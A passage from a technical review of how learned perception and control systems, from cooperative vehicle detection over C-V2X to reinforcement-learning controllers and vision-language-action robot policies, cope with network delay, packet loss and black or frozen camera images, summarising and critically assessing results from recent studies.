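Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured how much data such a link can carry. They drove three cars through junctions, motorway ramps and car parks. The cars had lidar, cameras and C-V2X radios, which let vehicles communicate directly. A roadside unit at one junction had a lidar and the same kind of radio. The team then used the radio measurements to estimate how well six feature-sharing methods would detect cars.

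V2VNet, the method that sends the most data, needs 10 megabytes per frame from each partner, which would take about 64 seconds to arrive from just one. With three partners and an unlimited network, V2VNet scored 81 at an overlap threshold of 0.3. Over the measured link it scored 32, slightly worse than the 34 to 38 that cars scored individually with their own lidar. Adding partners made V2VNet perform worse because they competed for the same channel.

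CoSDH sends only the most useful features, about 60 kilobytes per partner, but transmission still takes 298 milliseconds from one partner and 893 from three. With three partners, its score fell only from 81 to 75 at the loose threshold, but from 52 to 41 at a threshold of 0.7, where small position errors matter more. The delay probably did less harm because many vehicles in car parks and at junctions are slow or stationary.

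Packets can still be lost when cars send smaller messages. Wu and colleagues also had each car send only a reduced set of the lidar points that fell on other cars, selected using ground-truth labels. These messages fitted within the link's capacity and the delay was about 31 milliseconds, but 38% of packets were lost and accuracy was still lower than with a perfect network.

These figures apply to one older generation of C-V2X radio and four participants. The delays would be shorter with a faster radio and could be longer in heavy traffic.

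### Simulated delay

Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, tried to make late features useful. Their system shifts the latest features to account for the vehicles' known movement and uses the result as its starting point. A second network estimates a correction from four earlier frames. A gate applies this correction mainly where there appear to be objects, so most of the original features remain even if the motion estimate is poor.

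The tests used DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, with simulated delays. The table compares the system's average precision, at an overlap threshold of 0.7, with that of LRCP, a method that corrects for delay more directly.

| Average delay, irregular | LRCP | Temporal Residual Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| 100 ms | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| 300 ms | 63.9 | 64.0 |
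| 500 ms | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| 500 ms, with blocks of features missing | 60.4 | 62.1 |

The new method was better only at long delays. At 300 milliseconds, moving the features without learned correction scored 62.2, the full system scored 64.0, and a perfect correction would have scored 66.0. The full system therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement.

The score that drops only three points at 500 milliseconds is an average over all vehicles, including parked ones and those that the receiving car can see for itself, so the small drop is consistent with the example of the displaced car. The score doesn't separately measure how well the system locates a fast car that only the roadside unit can see, and locating such cars is the main reason for sharing data. Yazgan and colleagues state that their missing blocks are a severe stress test and don't represent a calibrated radio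 channel.

### Simulated packet loss

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) simulated packet loss in *LR-V2X*. Their sender compresses the feature grid from 8 megabytes to 128 kilobytes. The receiver spreads the features that arrive into the gaps, then a second network refines the partly rebuilt grid using the receiver's own view of the scene. They trained without packet loss but added random noise to the partly rebuilt grid, which taught the second network not to rely on it completely.

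On DAIR-V2X, accuracy at an overlap of 0.5 fell from 76.2 with no packet loss to 66.9 when 90% of packets were lost independently, and to 64.2 when the losses came in clusters. A method that sends the full 8 megabytes scored slightly higher than 64.2, at 65.1, partly because a tenth of 8 megabytes is more data than the complete compressed message.

It is unclear how much of the benefit from sharing remains at 90% loss. Yang and colleagues give a score of 59.3 for a car that shares nothing, which would leave a benefit of 7.6 points. But that car's scores at short, medium and long range are identical to those of a system that shares lists of objects and has an overall score of 66.3, so one of these entries is probably wrong. The car that shares nothing also has higher reported scores at medium and long range than LR-V2X under heavy loss, so the real benefit could be close to zero.

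A second collection of recordings, V2XREAL, separates the results by type of object.

| Accuracy at an overlap of 0.5 | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 17.2 | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| LR-V2X, no loss | 73.9 | 17.4 | 43.6 |
| LR-V2X, 90% loss | 63.6 | 12.2 | 40.0 |

Sharing greatly improved vehicle detection, even with heavy loss, but made pedestrian detection worse, even on a perfect network. Sharing raw lidar points had almost the same effect on pedestrian detection, so the cause isn't specific to LR-V2X. A small error in aligning the two views may be the cause. A half-metre shift barely changes how much a truck's box overlaps the truck, but it can move a pedestrian's box off the pedestrian.

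### Loss and delay on the same link

The simulated tests leave out the time a message takes to send. Wu and colleagues' figures for CoSDH correspond to a sending rate of about 0.2 megabytes per second. The sending times in the table for other message sizes are based on that rate.

| System | Data per partner and frame | Time to send | Distance a car covers at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSDH | 0.06 MB | 0.3 seconds | 6 metres |
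| LR-V2X | 0.13 MB | 0.6 seconds | 13 metres |
| Temporal Residual Bottleneck | 1.01 MB | 5 seconds | 101 metres |

On that link, the Temporal Residual Bottleneck's messages would be delayed by about ten times the longest average delay in its tests. LR-V2X's messages would be more than half a second old when they arrived, but its tests assumed that every surviving packet arrived on time. Storing the features in a more compact number format would shorten both delays, but neither system's results can be applied directly to the measured radio.

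Another way to save data is to send only what has changed. *CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sends the features of moving or newly visible objects and reuses stored features for the static parts of the scene. As with difference frames in compressed video, a lost update could leave outdated information in place. For example, if the update that removes a departed car is lost, the receiver may keep showing that car until a later update replaces it.

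### Tests of the whole vehicle

Detection scores don't show whether a car would crash. A detector may miss a parked car 60 metres away without affecting the drive, but one missed pedestrian directly ahead could be fatal. Whole-vehicle tests instead count collisions, traffic violations and completed journeys.

In AVFI's simulator tests, altered images and delayed commands both led to more traffic violations per kilometre. The tests used a single neural network between the camera and the steering. Commercial driving software usually has more stages, including an object tracker, which combines each new detection with a prediction from earlier ones.

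Suppose the car ahead stays 20 metres away, and one corrupted reading puts it at 10. If the tracker moves 30% of the way from its prediction to each new reading, it reports 17 metres. After four more good readings, the error shrinks from 3 metres to 0.7. At ten readings a second, that takes 0.4 seconds, which is often too short for the following car to brake much. Many trackers also reject readings too far from the prediction, so the corrupted one would have no effect. But if the tracker accepts five corrupted readings in a row, the error grows to 8.3 metres.

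*ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by several of AVFI's developers, tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Several weeks of random faults produced no dangerous outcome. The researchers then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables affect one another, to predict which faults would leave the car with less room than it needed to stop. This search found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours. Many of the faults changed values inside the driving software, so the numbers don't apply directly to damaged sensor data. The results still show that a long series of harmless random faults is weak evidence of safety, because a fault may be dangerous only when another car is close or has just appeared.

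In Yuan and Kurdahi's more recent hardware-in-the-loop tests, described earlier, the car often failed to overtake when the rig dropped 10% of camera frames. Overtaking is difficult even without faults, so the lost frames may not explain every failure. But repeated loss is harder for a tracker to handle than one bad reading. At 10 frames per second with 10% independent loss, a camera would lose about ten frames during a ten-second manoeuvre and have a 60% chance of losing at least two in a row.

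## Delay, jitter and loss in learned control

A late or missing reading matters more when a machine acts on it. A balancing robot that reacts 80 milliseconds late pushes against a tilt that has already changed, and the push creates a new tilt to correct. Many learned controllers for such machines are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it learns for turning inputs into actions is called its policy.

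### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models the task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The policy should make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

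A control process has the Markov property if the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy that receives the current state then needs no memory, because earlier states and actions would not improve predictions of what happens next. For a pole balanced on a cart, the state has to include the velocities of the cart and pole as well as their positions.

### Old readings and recent actions

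When observations arrive late, the latest one may not give a policy enough information to choose its next action. Suppose a robot on a straight track moves 1 metre forwards or backwards at each step and should stay near the 12-metre mark. Its position readings are two steps old, and the latest one is 10 metres. The robot is now at 12 metres if it has since moved forwards twice, or at 8 metres if it has moved backwards twice. A policy that receives only the number 10 has to treat both cases alike.

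Adding the last two actions to the input solves the problem, because 10 metres followed by two forward moves can only mean 12. For a delay of k steps, the input becomes

x = (state k steps ago, the k actions since then)

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, call x the augmented state. Earlier theoretical work proved that replacing the state with x turns any process with a constant delay into an ordinary Markov decision process. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, x gives only probabilities for the robot's present position, but older data would not improve them. Only the total delay matters, whether it arises in the sensor, the computer or the motor.

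The drawback is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With two actions and a ten-step delay, each state becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, augmented states. With five actions, each becomes nearly 10 million. *CALF* cites a proof that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

A neural network doesn't store each combination separately, and its input grows by only one action per step of delay. For a simulated four-legged robot with 27 numbers in its state and eight in each action, a 20-step delay adds 160 numbers. But the network still has to learn from examples spread over many more situations. The method that Lee and colleagues build on makes learning easier by using a second network to estimate future rewards from the original states, which have arrived by the time of training. Only the policy has to use the augmented state.

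### Why random delay is harder

With a fixed two-step delay, the robot has always taken exactly two actions since the latest reading. If the delay varies, that reading might be one step old or four, and several readings may arrive together or out of order. Lee and colleagues found that policies did worse when they used readings in the order they arrived instead of the order the sensor produced them, and the difference grew as delays became more random.

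Timestamps give the age of a reading but not how long the next command will take to reach the machine. Wikman and colleagues point out that a remote policy therefore can't determine which of its earlier commands will take effect before the new one. The augmented state requires this information.

One remedy is to make the delay constant. Lee and colleagues hold every reading until its delay reaches the maximum. If the maximum is 20 steps, a reading that arrives after three steps waits another 17. Methods for constant delay then work unchanged. Scores with random delays of up to 20 steps were close to those with a constant delay of 20, but the waiting makes the two conditions identical, so this comparison mainly tests whether the software works correctly.

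The same experiments show how much waiting reduces performance. Delays were equally likely to take any value from one step to the maximum, so a maximum of 20 steps gives an average of 10.5. The fairest comparison is therefore with a constant delay of 10 steps.

| Simulated machine | Score, constant delay of 10 steps | Score, random delay of 1 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,832 | 1,977 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,282 | 3,727 |
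| Hopper | 2,129 | 1,347 |
| Walker | 2,332 | 1,026 |
| Humanoid | 2,892 | 1,144 |
| Inverted pendulum | 935 | 567 |

Random delay lowered all six scores although the average delay hardly changed.

Wikman and colleagues avoid the wait by putting an action buffer on the machine. The policy sends a grid of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time. If a message based on a reading from step 17 arrives at step 20, the buffer selects the third row, which the policy prepared for a three-step delay. The machine carries out the first action in that row at step 20 and continues along the row until another message arrives. For each row, the policy has to predict which earlier commands the machine will carry out before that row starts. It does this by treating all of them as having the same delay as the new one, which works best when delays change slowly.

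The tests used simulated robots, with 5% noise added to the actions. Without noise, the simulators' physics is deterministic, so a policy with an old state and all later actions could in theory calculate the present state exactly. With delays recorded on a university library's Wi-Fi, the method scored 5,606 on the humanoid, compared with 1,008 for the better of two methods that always assumed the longest delay. With delays from a simulated queue, its advantage on the humanoid was small, and one of the other two methods scored higher on the ant.

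Wikman and colleagues also tested the constant-delay methods with shorter assumed delays, which the real delays sometimes exceeded. Their own method was then best in 15 of 25 comparisons. A well-chosen constant delay can therefore work nearly as well as their method, or better, but the engineer has to find it for each machine and network.

### Training with simulated network faults

A more general approach is to include network faults in training so that the policy learns to handle them. *CALF* does this with a service between the policy and its environment that processes one message at a time. The service drops each message with a set probability and otherwise forwards it after a delay drawn from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. It can also replay recorded delays. The learning algorithm needs no changes, but training on CartPole runs at about half the speed.

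Purves and Liò, who built the service, tested it on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It gets one point per step, and the trial ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far. In MiniGrid, an agent that sees only a small area must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Ten policies were trained without network faults, ten with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, and ten with a mixture of delay, jitter and loss typical of normal Wi-Fi. All of them could use some past observations, and each was run 50 times on each network. In the tests on real networks, the task ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and the policy ran on a desktop machine. Degraded Wi-Fi was real Wi-Fi with extra faults added by netem.

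| CartPole score, by test network | Trained without faults | Trained with fixed delay | Trained with all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 482 | 476 |
| Simulated Wi-Fi (30 ± 10 ms, 2% loss) | 310 | 468 | 472 |
| Real Ethernet (2 ± 0.5 ms, no loss) | 288 | 425 | 458 |
| Real Wi-Fi (30 ± 10 ms, 2% loss) | 173 | 348 | 442 |
| Degraded Wi-Fi (80 ± 40 ms, 10% loss) | 92 | 218 | 378 |

| MiniGrid success rate, by test network | Trained without faults | Trained with fixed delay | Trained with all faults |
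|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Simulated Wi-Fi | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Real Ethernet | 73% | 84% | 85% |
| Real Wi-Fi | 61% | 77% | 81% |
| Degraded Wi-Fi | 44% | 64% | 74% |

On degraded Wi-Fi, CartPole policies trained without faults lost 81% of their score, while those trained with all the faults lost 21%. The corresponding losses in MiniGrid were 53% and 17%. Training with faults reduced performance without a network by 19 points in CartPole and 5 percentage points in MiniGrid. The faults do less harm in MiniGrid because a late move usually just wastes time, whereas a late push in CartPole can let the pole fall.

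Over Ethernet, the scores of CartPole policies trained without faults fell from 495 to 288, although the link lost no packets and added only 2 milliseconds of delay, a tenth of a control step at 50 steps per second. That drop is just over half of their fall to 92 on degraded Wi-Fi, and the policies did slightly worse than on simulated Wi-Fi with 15 times the delay. Something other than the link's delay and loss probably explains much of the drop, perhaps the change from a simulator that waits for each action to two computers working separately. Training with faults helped over Ethernet too, but the full fall from 495 to 92 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of a bad network.

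Real Wi-Fi also reduced performance more than simulated Wi-Fi did, possibly because real delays have a long right tail. The slowest 5% of round trips took more than 68 milliseconds on the real network, compared with about 46 milliseconds for a normal distribution with the simulated settings.

Purves and Liò also removed the network from the control loop by running a CartPole policy on the Raspberry Pi. This reduced the typical response time from 38 to 6 milliseconds and raised the score from 448 to 472. It is only possible when the policy is small enough to run on the machine's own computer.

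### Jitter and loss compared with latency

Purves and Liò trained CartPole policies with different faults, tested them all on degraded Wi-Fi, and concluded from the results that jitter and loss do more harm than constant latency.

| Faults in training | Score on degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Fixed delay of 50 ms | 275 |
| Random delay only | 315 |
| 10% loss only | 308 |
| All three | 378 |

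This experiment varied the faults in training but always tested policies on a network with latency, jitter and loss. It shows which training best prepares a policy for that network. Measuring the harm from each fault would require testing the same policy with each fault alone.

The amounts of each fault used in training also favour jitter and loss. Training with loss used the test network's 10% rate, and training with random delay used its 40-millisecond spread, but the fixed delay was only 50 milliseconds, while the test network averaged 80. The random delay also includes some latency. It is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and setting the negative values to zero raises the average to 40/√(2π), or about 16 milliseconds. Purves and Liò acknowledge that the average is positive.

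The differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. Both of the study's CartPole comparisons include training with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, apparently under identical conditions, but the score was 218 in one and 275 in the other. This 57-point gap is larger than the 40-point gap between fixed and random delay in the table. Each score is an average over ten policies, and the 40-point gap is only about 1.8 standard errors.

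So the ranking of the three faults is not established, but the advice to train with all of them has better support. The mixed training gave the best score even though it was much milder than the test network, with an average delay of only 30 milliseconds. The faults also tend to occur together. In tests of remote control over 5G, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) found that congestion made delays longer and more variable. Prioritizing the control traffic brought task completion time close to its uncongested level.

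### Fixed and random delay in HR3L

In *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, Talli, Mason and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary learned policy with their own system, HR3L, on 25 simulated control tasks. They varied the faults present during deployment and trained both systems with the faults they would face. In HR3L, the sensor's computer converts each state into a short list of features. It also learns a table of numbers for predicting the next features from the current ones and the latest action. When a message is late or missing, the controller applies this table repeatedly to estimate the present features.

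The ordinary policy received the last few actions as input, as in the augmented state. It lost 35% to 45% of the best fault-free score on average with fixed delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds, and 80% with random delays recorded on a 5G test system. HR3L lost about a third as much under random delay, and on most tasks it did not do much worse than under fixed delay.

The ordinary policy's results suggest that jitter is worse than latency, but some of the difference could come from longer delays, because the experiment didn't match the average length of the fixed and random delays. HR3L's results also suggest that jitter does much less damage to a controller that knows the age of each message and can predict forwards from it.

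Talli and colleagues also tested bursty loss with the Gilbert–Elliott model. Bad periods lasted ten messages, or 100 milliseconds, on average. During them the channel dropped either 40% or 70% of messages, for overall loss rates of about 4.5% and 7.3%. The ordinary policy coped with the lower rate but did much worse at the higher one, while HR3L remained robust. However, HR3L failed to learn three of the 25 tasks at all.

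### Three kinds of latency in RobustRLlib

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, provide a library for testing policies under many kinds of disturbance. It has three ways to disrupt timing during a test:

- Observation delay gives the policy an older reading, and can estimate values between two readings to create delays shorter than one step.
- Action delay makes the machine carry out a command from several steps earlier.
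- Control-period variation makes each command last for a random length of time.

The library's results show that latency alone can be very harmful. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper, each trial had a constant action delay of one or two steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). Even without jitter within a trial, policies from the strongest algorithms lost about two-thirds of their score. Chen and colleagues explain that a late action makes a balancing machine fall instead of just slowing it down. The library lists no corresponding tool for packet loss, so these results don't show how loss compares with delay.

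A high score under other disturbances didn't guarantee that a policy could handle delay. Chen and colleagues delayed a simulated humanoid's actions by 20 to 80 milliseconds and counted how often the robot lasted 20 seconds. With the two policies that scored highest under other difficult conditions, it lasted that long in only about a quarter of the trials.

### What classical control theory can guarantee

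Engineers studied control over unreliable networks long before they used neural networks as controllers. For simple systems, their theory can give the longest delay or highest loss rate at which a machine remains stable. Suppose a machine's error grows by 20% at each step if nothing corrects it, and the controller subtracts c times the error from d steps ago:

next error = 1.2 × current error − c × error d steps ago

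The error dies away only if c lies within a certain range, which becomes narrower as the delay increases.

| Delay in steps | Values of c that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | None |

A controller with c = 0.8 works well without delay and still works with a one-step delay, but with a two-step delay its corrections make the error grow. Reducing c to 0.4 makes the machine stable again. With a five-step delay, no value of c works. A controller that also uses its own recent actions to predict the present error can tolerate longer delays.

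A similar calculation gives a limit for loss. Suppose readings arrive without delay, and the controller cancels the whole error when a reading arrives and does nothing when one is lost. Small disturbances keep creating new errors. Each loss multiplies the squared error by 1.2², or 1.44. If losses are independent, the average squared error stays bounded only if 1.44 times the loss rate is less than 1, so the loss rate must be below about 69%.

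For systems with many variables, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that they can prove will keep shrinking. When there is a delay, this quantity must also include the recent past. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes Lyapunov–Krasovskii methods for this. Such proofs hold only if the machine matches the equations and the network stays within the assumed limits. For example, a proof that assumes a maximum delay does not cover normally distributed delays, which have no maximum.

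The policies in these experiments have no comparable guarantee. A neural network may respond strongly to one error and weakly to another, so there is no single c to check against a table. Alves Neto lists proof of stability among the open problems for reinforcement learning with delays. Wikman and colleagues leave open whether training with their method always converges to a policy, and whether that policy is optimal. Even a proof of both would not show that the machine stays upright at a given delay.

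For now, engineers have to rely on tests. If a policy keeps the pole up in all of 50 independent trials, its failure rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the network's delays changed, engineers would have to run new trials, whereas the table above already covers every constant delay.

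## Black and frozen camera images in robot control

The controllers in the previous section read a small set of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, but robots that handle household objects usually depend on cameras. A failed camera may keep sending black images or repeat the same image. Neither fault produces an error signal.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Many VLAs output several actions at once, and the robot carries out some of them before the model gets new images. In the simulated tests below, each action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot carries out 20 actions a second. The VLA π0.5 gets new images after every five actions,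 and Nvidia's GR00T after every eight.

These robots have two kinds of camera. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and shows the object up close, while a third-person or scene camera gives a broader view of the arm and workspace (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*). Many VLAs also receive proprioception, which is data on the robot's own position based on sensors in its joints. In the simulated tests, these data give the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of its two fingers.

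### One faulty camera out of two

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception, then corrupted the images from one camera while the other kept working. They either set every pixel to zero (black) or repeated the image from the moment the fault began (frozen). They ran 450 episodes per condition on tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table shows success rates for the policies with proprioception when the fault began at the start of the episode.

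| Camera images | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0% |

Freezing the image was worse than blacking it out for both cameras and both policies. Frozen images also cause failures in policies other than VLAs. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, tested two other types of learned policy on turning a valve and opening a hatch. When the first wrist image was repeated throughout the episode, the policies never succeeded, although they still received current joint readings.

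### Task success and physical safety

Suh and colleagues also measured contact, force and joint motion, because a success rate doesn't show what the robot does when it fails. They used 150 episodes per condition, all from one of the three groups of LIBERO tasks. The table shows the results for π0.5 with proprioception, with normal images and with a wrist-camera fault from the start.

| Measure | Normal | Black | Frozen |
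|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the task succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Episodes in which another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Time steps with contact with other objects | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes with sustained force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Within the first 105 steps, other objects moved in 2.0% of episodes with black images and 23.3% with frozen ones. The difference therefore isn't explained by failed episodes usually lasting longer, which leaves more time for accidents. Two faults can also lead to the same success rate but very different physical risks. Without proprioception, π0.5 almost always failed with either fault, yet a joint exceeded its speed limit in 21.3% of episodes with black images and 65.3% with frozen ones.

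Measurements of physical safety also need a fault-free baseline. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeVLA-Bench* that 15 policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of fault-free episodes. Their violations include moving another object by more than 5 millimetres, whereas the limit in the table is 2 centimetres. A tester who applied one limit to faulty runs and the other to normal runs could greatly misjudge the harm from the fault.

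### How a frozen image misleads the policy

Suppose a robot's hand is 20 centimetres to the right of a bowl when its wrist camera freezes.

1. The frozen image is still accurate, so the policy correctly moves the hand to the left.
2. A quarter of a second later, the hand is slightly closer, but the image hasn't changed. Moving left is still correct.
3. When the hand reaches the bowl, the image still shows the bowl 20 centimetres away. The policy may move the hand further left when it should close the gripper.
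4. Each command is relative to the hand's present position, so the hand can keep going, push other objects or approach the limits of its joints. No new wrist image arrives to correct it.

With the constant delays in the previous section, an observation was always the same age. A frozen image keeps getting older.

The commands in the simulated tests fit this explanation. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of these commands with those in matching normal runs, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With a frozen wrist camera, the median was at least 0.99 during the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, it had fallen to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, so the commands had almost no relation to the normal ones. With a black wrist camera, the median was still about 0.75 over the same steps.

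π0.5's movement commands were nearly the same size whether the wrist camera image was black or frozen, so larger commands probably don't explain why freezing did more harm. A black image, unlike a frozen one, gives the policy no false position to follow, but it does disrupt gripper control. The policies switched more often between opening and closing the gripper, and without proprioception they often closed it long before it reached the object.

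### Faults that begin after grasping

The effect of a fault also depends on when it begins. π0.5 still succeeded in 69.3% of episodes when the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, but in only 6.7% when the scene camera froze at that stage. A held object moves with the wrist camera, so it looks much the same throughout, but the robot still has to find the place to put it down.

Another test supports this explanation. Suh and colleagues gave the policy a current image from one camera and a ten-frame-old image from the other, then checked which image its action matched better. For π0.5 with proprioception, the action matched the scene camera's image better in 61.5% of cases while the robot was carrying an object, but in only 23.0% early in the task.

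Black images from the wrist camera caused more drops than frozen ones. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot dropped the object when the camera fault began after the gripper had closed.

| Policy | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| GR00T without proprioception | 42.7% | 6.7% |

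The first two differences amount to three or four drops in 150 episodes and could be due to chance, but the other two are much too large for that. Freezing may cause fewer drops because the repeated image usually still shows an object in the gripper, which in training was associated with keeping the gripper closed. For scene-camera faults, the policies with proprioception dropped slightly more objects when the image was frozen than when it was black, though again the numbers were small.

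### Ten trials on a real robot

Suh and colleagues also trained π0.5 to put a block in a bowl with a real WidowX arm, and ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start. With proprioception, it succeeded in all ten normal trials, in nine with a black scene camera image and in five with a frozen one. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera image was black or frozen.

These results confirm that the wrist camera is critical, but they are weaker evidence that a frozen image is worse than a black one. If the two scene-camera faults were equally harmful, a difference at least as large as nine to five would occur about 14% of the time. No trials succeeded under either wrist-camera fault, so the success rates can't show which of those is worse.

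The real robot, a WidowX arm, also touched other objects in two of its nine successful trials when the scene camera's images were black. One of the clearest effects in simulation occurred when the wrist camera failed from the start. GR00T's simulated arm came close to a joint limit in 81.3% of episodes with frozen images and 20.7% with black ones. On the real arm, frozen images didn't reliably bring the joints closer to their limits than black ones did.

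### When proprioception matters

Proprioception helped most when images were black. Without it, π0.5's success rate with a black wrist camera fell from 21.3% to zero, and GR00T's from 8.0% to zero. With a frozen wrist camera, success rates were almost zero with or without proprioception.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested VLAs with changes to the robot's hardware and set-up, including random noise in the hand position and orientation reported to the policy. Eight models had a combined success rate of 93.2% without noise and 93.1% at the middle of five noise levels, where position errors were typically about a centimetre in each direction.

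The two results are compatible because the cameras in the noise test were working. Proprioception adds little while the images show where the arm is, but becomes useful once they no longer do. Suh and colleagues also found little benefit from it when both cameras worked. In their tests, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of episodes with proprioception and 94.4% without it.

Proprioception can't replace every kind of visual information, because joint sensors can locate the robot's hand but not an object such as a bowl. When Suh and colleagues removed only the robot from the scene camera's images, π0.5 succeeded in 50.7% of episodes with proprioception and 13.3% without it. When they removed the objects from the wrist camera's images, it succeeded in 2.7% of episodes with or without proprioception.

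The noise test is also less informative about some models than the combined score suggests. Two of the eight never receive the report, so the noise couldn't affect them. X-VLA, which outputs target positions instead of relative movements, does use it, and its success fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest noise level. π0.5 barely changed, but the two studies disagree about whether its released version uses proprioception. Cui and colleagues list proprioception as an input, while Suh and colleagues, who trained their own version, state that the released one doesn't use it.

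In addition, the noise affected only the position reported to the policy, while the software that moves the arm still had the correct position. When Cui and colleagues added 2 centimetres of noise to that software's own estimate, one model succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 96% when the same noise affected only the reported position. A faulty joint sensor would normally affect both. Neither study combined a noisy position report with a failed camera, so it is unclear how accurate proprioception must be to help when a camera fails.

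### Training with black images and replacing faulty ones

Suh and colleagues tried two main ways to reduce the harm. The first was to replace some camera images with black ones during training. The table shows the success rates of π0.5 with proprioception, some averaged over two training runs.

| Black images in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
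| None | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Scene camera, 20% of examples | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Wrist camera, 20% of examples | 16.7% | 0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera, 10% each | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Training on black images from one camera also helped when that camera froze, but not when the other one failed. Engineers usually can't know in advance which camera will fail. Training on black images from both cameras worked well for black images but lost most of the benefit for frozen ones.

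The training also had physical side effects. For π0.5 without proprioception and with a frozen wrist camera, the training reduced the share of steps in which a joint moved too fast from 2.93% to 0.39%, but increased the share in which the robot touched other objects from 5.91% to 9.98%. The robot still never completed the task.

The second method needs no retraining. A VLA first converts each image into lists of numbers called embeddings. When an image was completely black or exactly repeated the previous one, the software replaced its embeddings with averages from normal images. This raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 68% when the scene camera was frozen from the start, and from zero to 26% when the wrist camera was frozen. It made almost no difference when the wrist camera's images were black.

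When the scene camera went black, substituting the average raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which other objects moved from 6.7% to 13.3%. The policy may treat the average as a real view and move more confidently than it should. When the wrist camera failed around the time of grasping, the substitution lowered success from 76.7% to 50.7% with black images and from 68.7% to 47.3% with frozen ones.

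Flagging outdated images to the policy has not yet solved the problem. In a smaller experiment, Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on some outdated images and added an input showing whether each image was current. With a frozen wrist camera, success rose from 2% to 10% when this input was added, but the test had only 50 episodes per condition, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Missing-camera flags and stopping the robot

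If the software detects a camera fault, it can mark the camera as missing instead of passing on bad images, but this is useful only if the policy has learned to act without the missing view. Jiang and colleagues tested this by removing cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks. When GR00T lost its wrist camera 30% of the way through, it completed an average of only 16.5% of the tasks it could complete with all cameras. Further training that included missing cameras raised this to 41.2%, and adding short-term predictions of the missing images raised it to 45.7%. The same combination didn't help π0.5, which went from 16.5% to 15.6% in this condition.

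When no camera provides current images, stopping may be the best option. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze both camera feeds to π0, an earlier version of π0.5, and it succeeded in only 3.05% of 2,000 episodes. A still image doesn't prove that a camera has frozen, because the robot may just have paused, so their system checks whether the motion in the images matches the commands and joint readings. It stopped the robot in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more small actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot won't hit anything as it stops.

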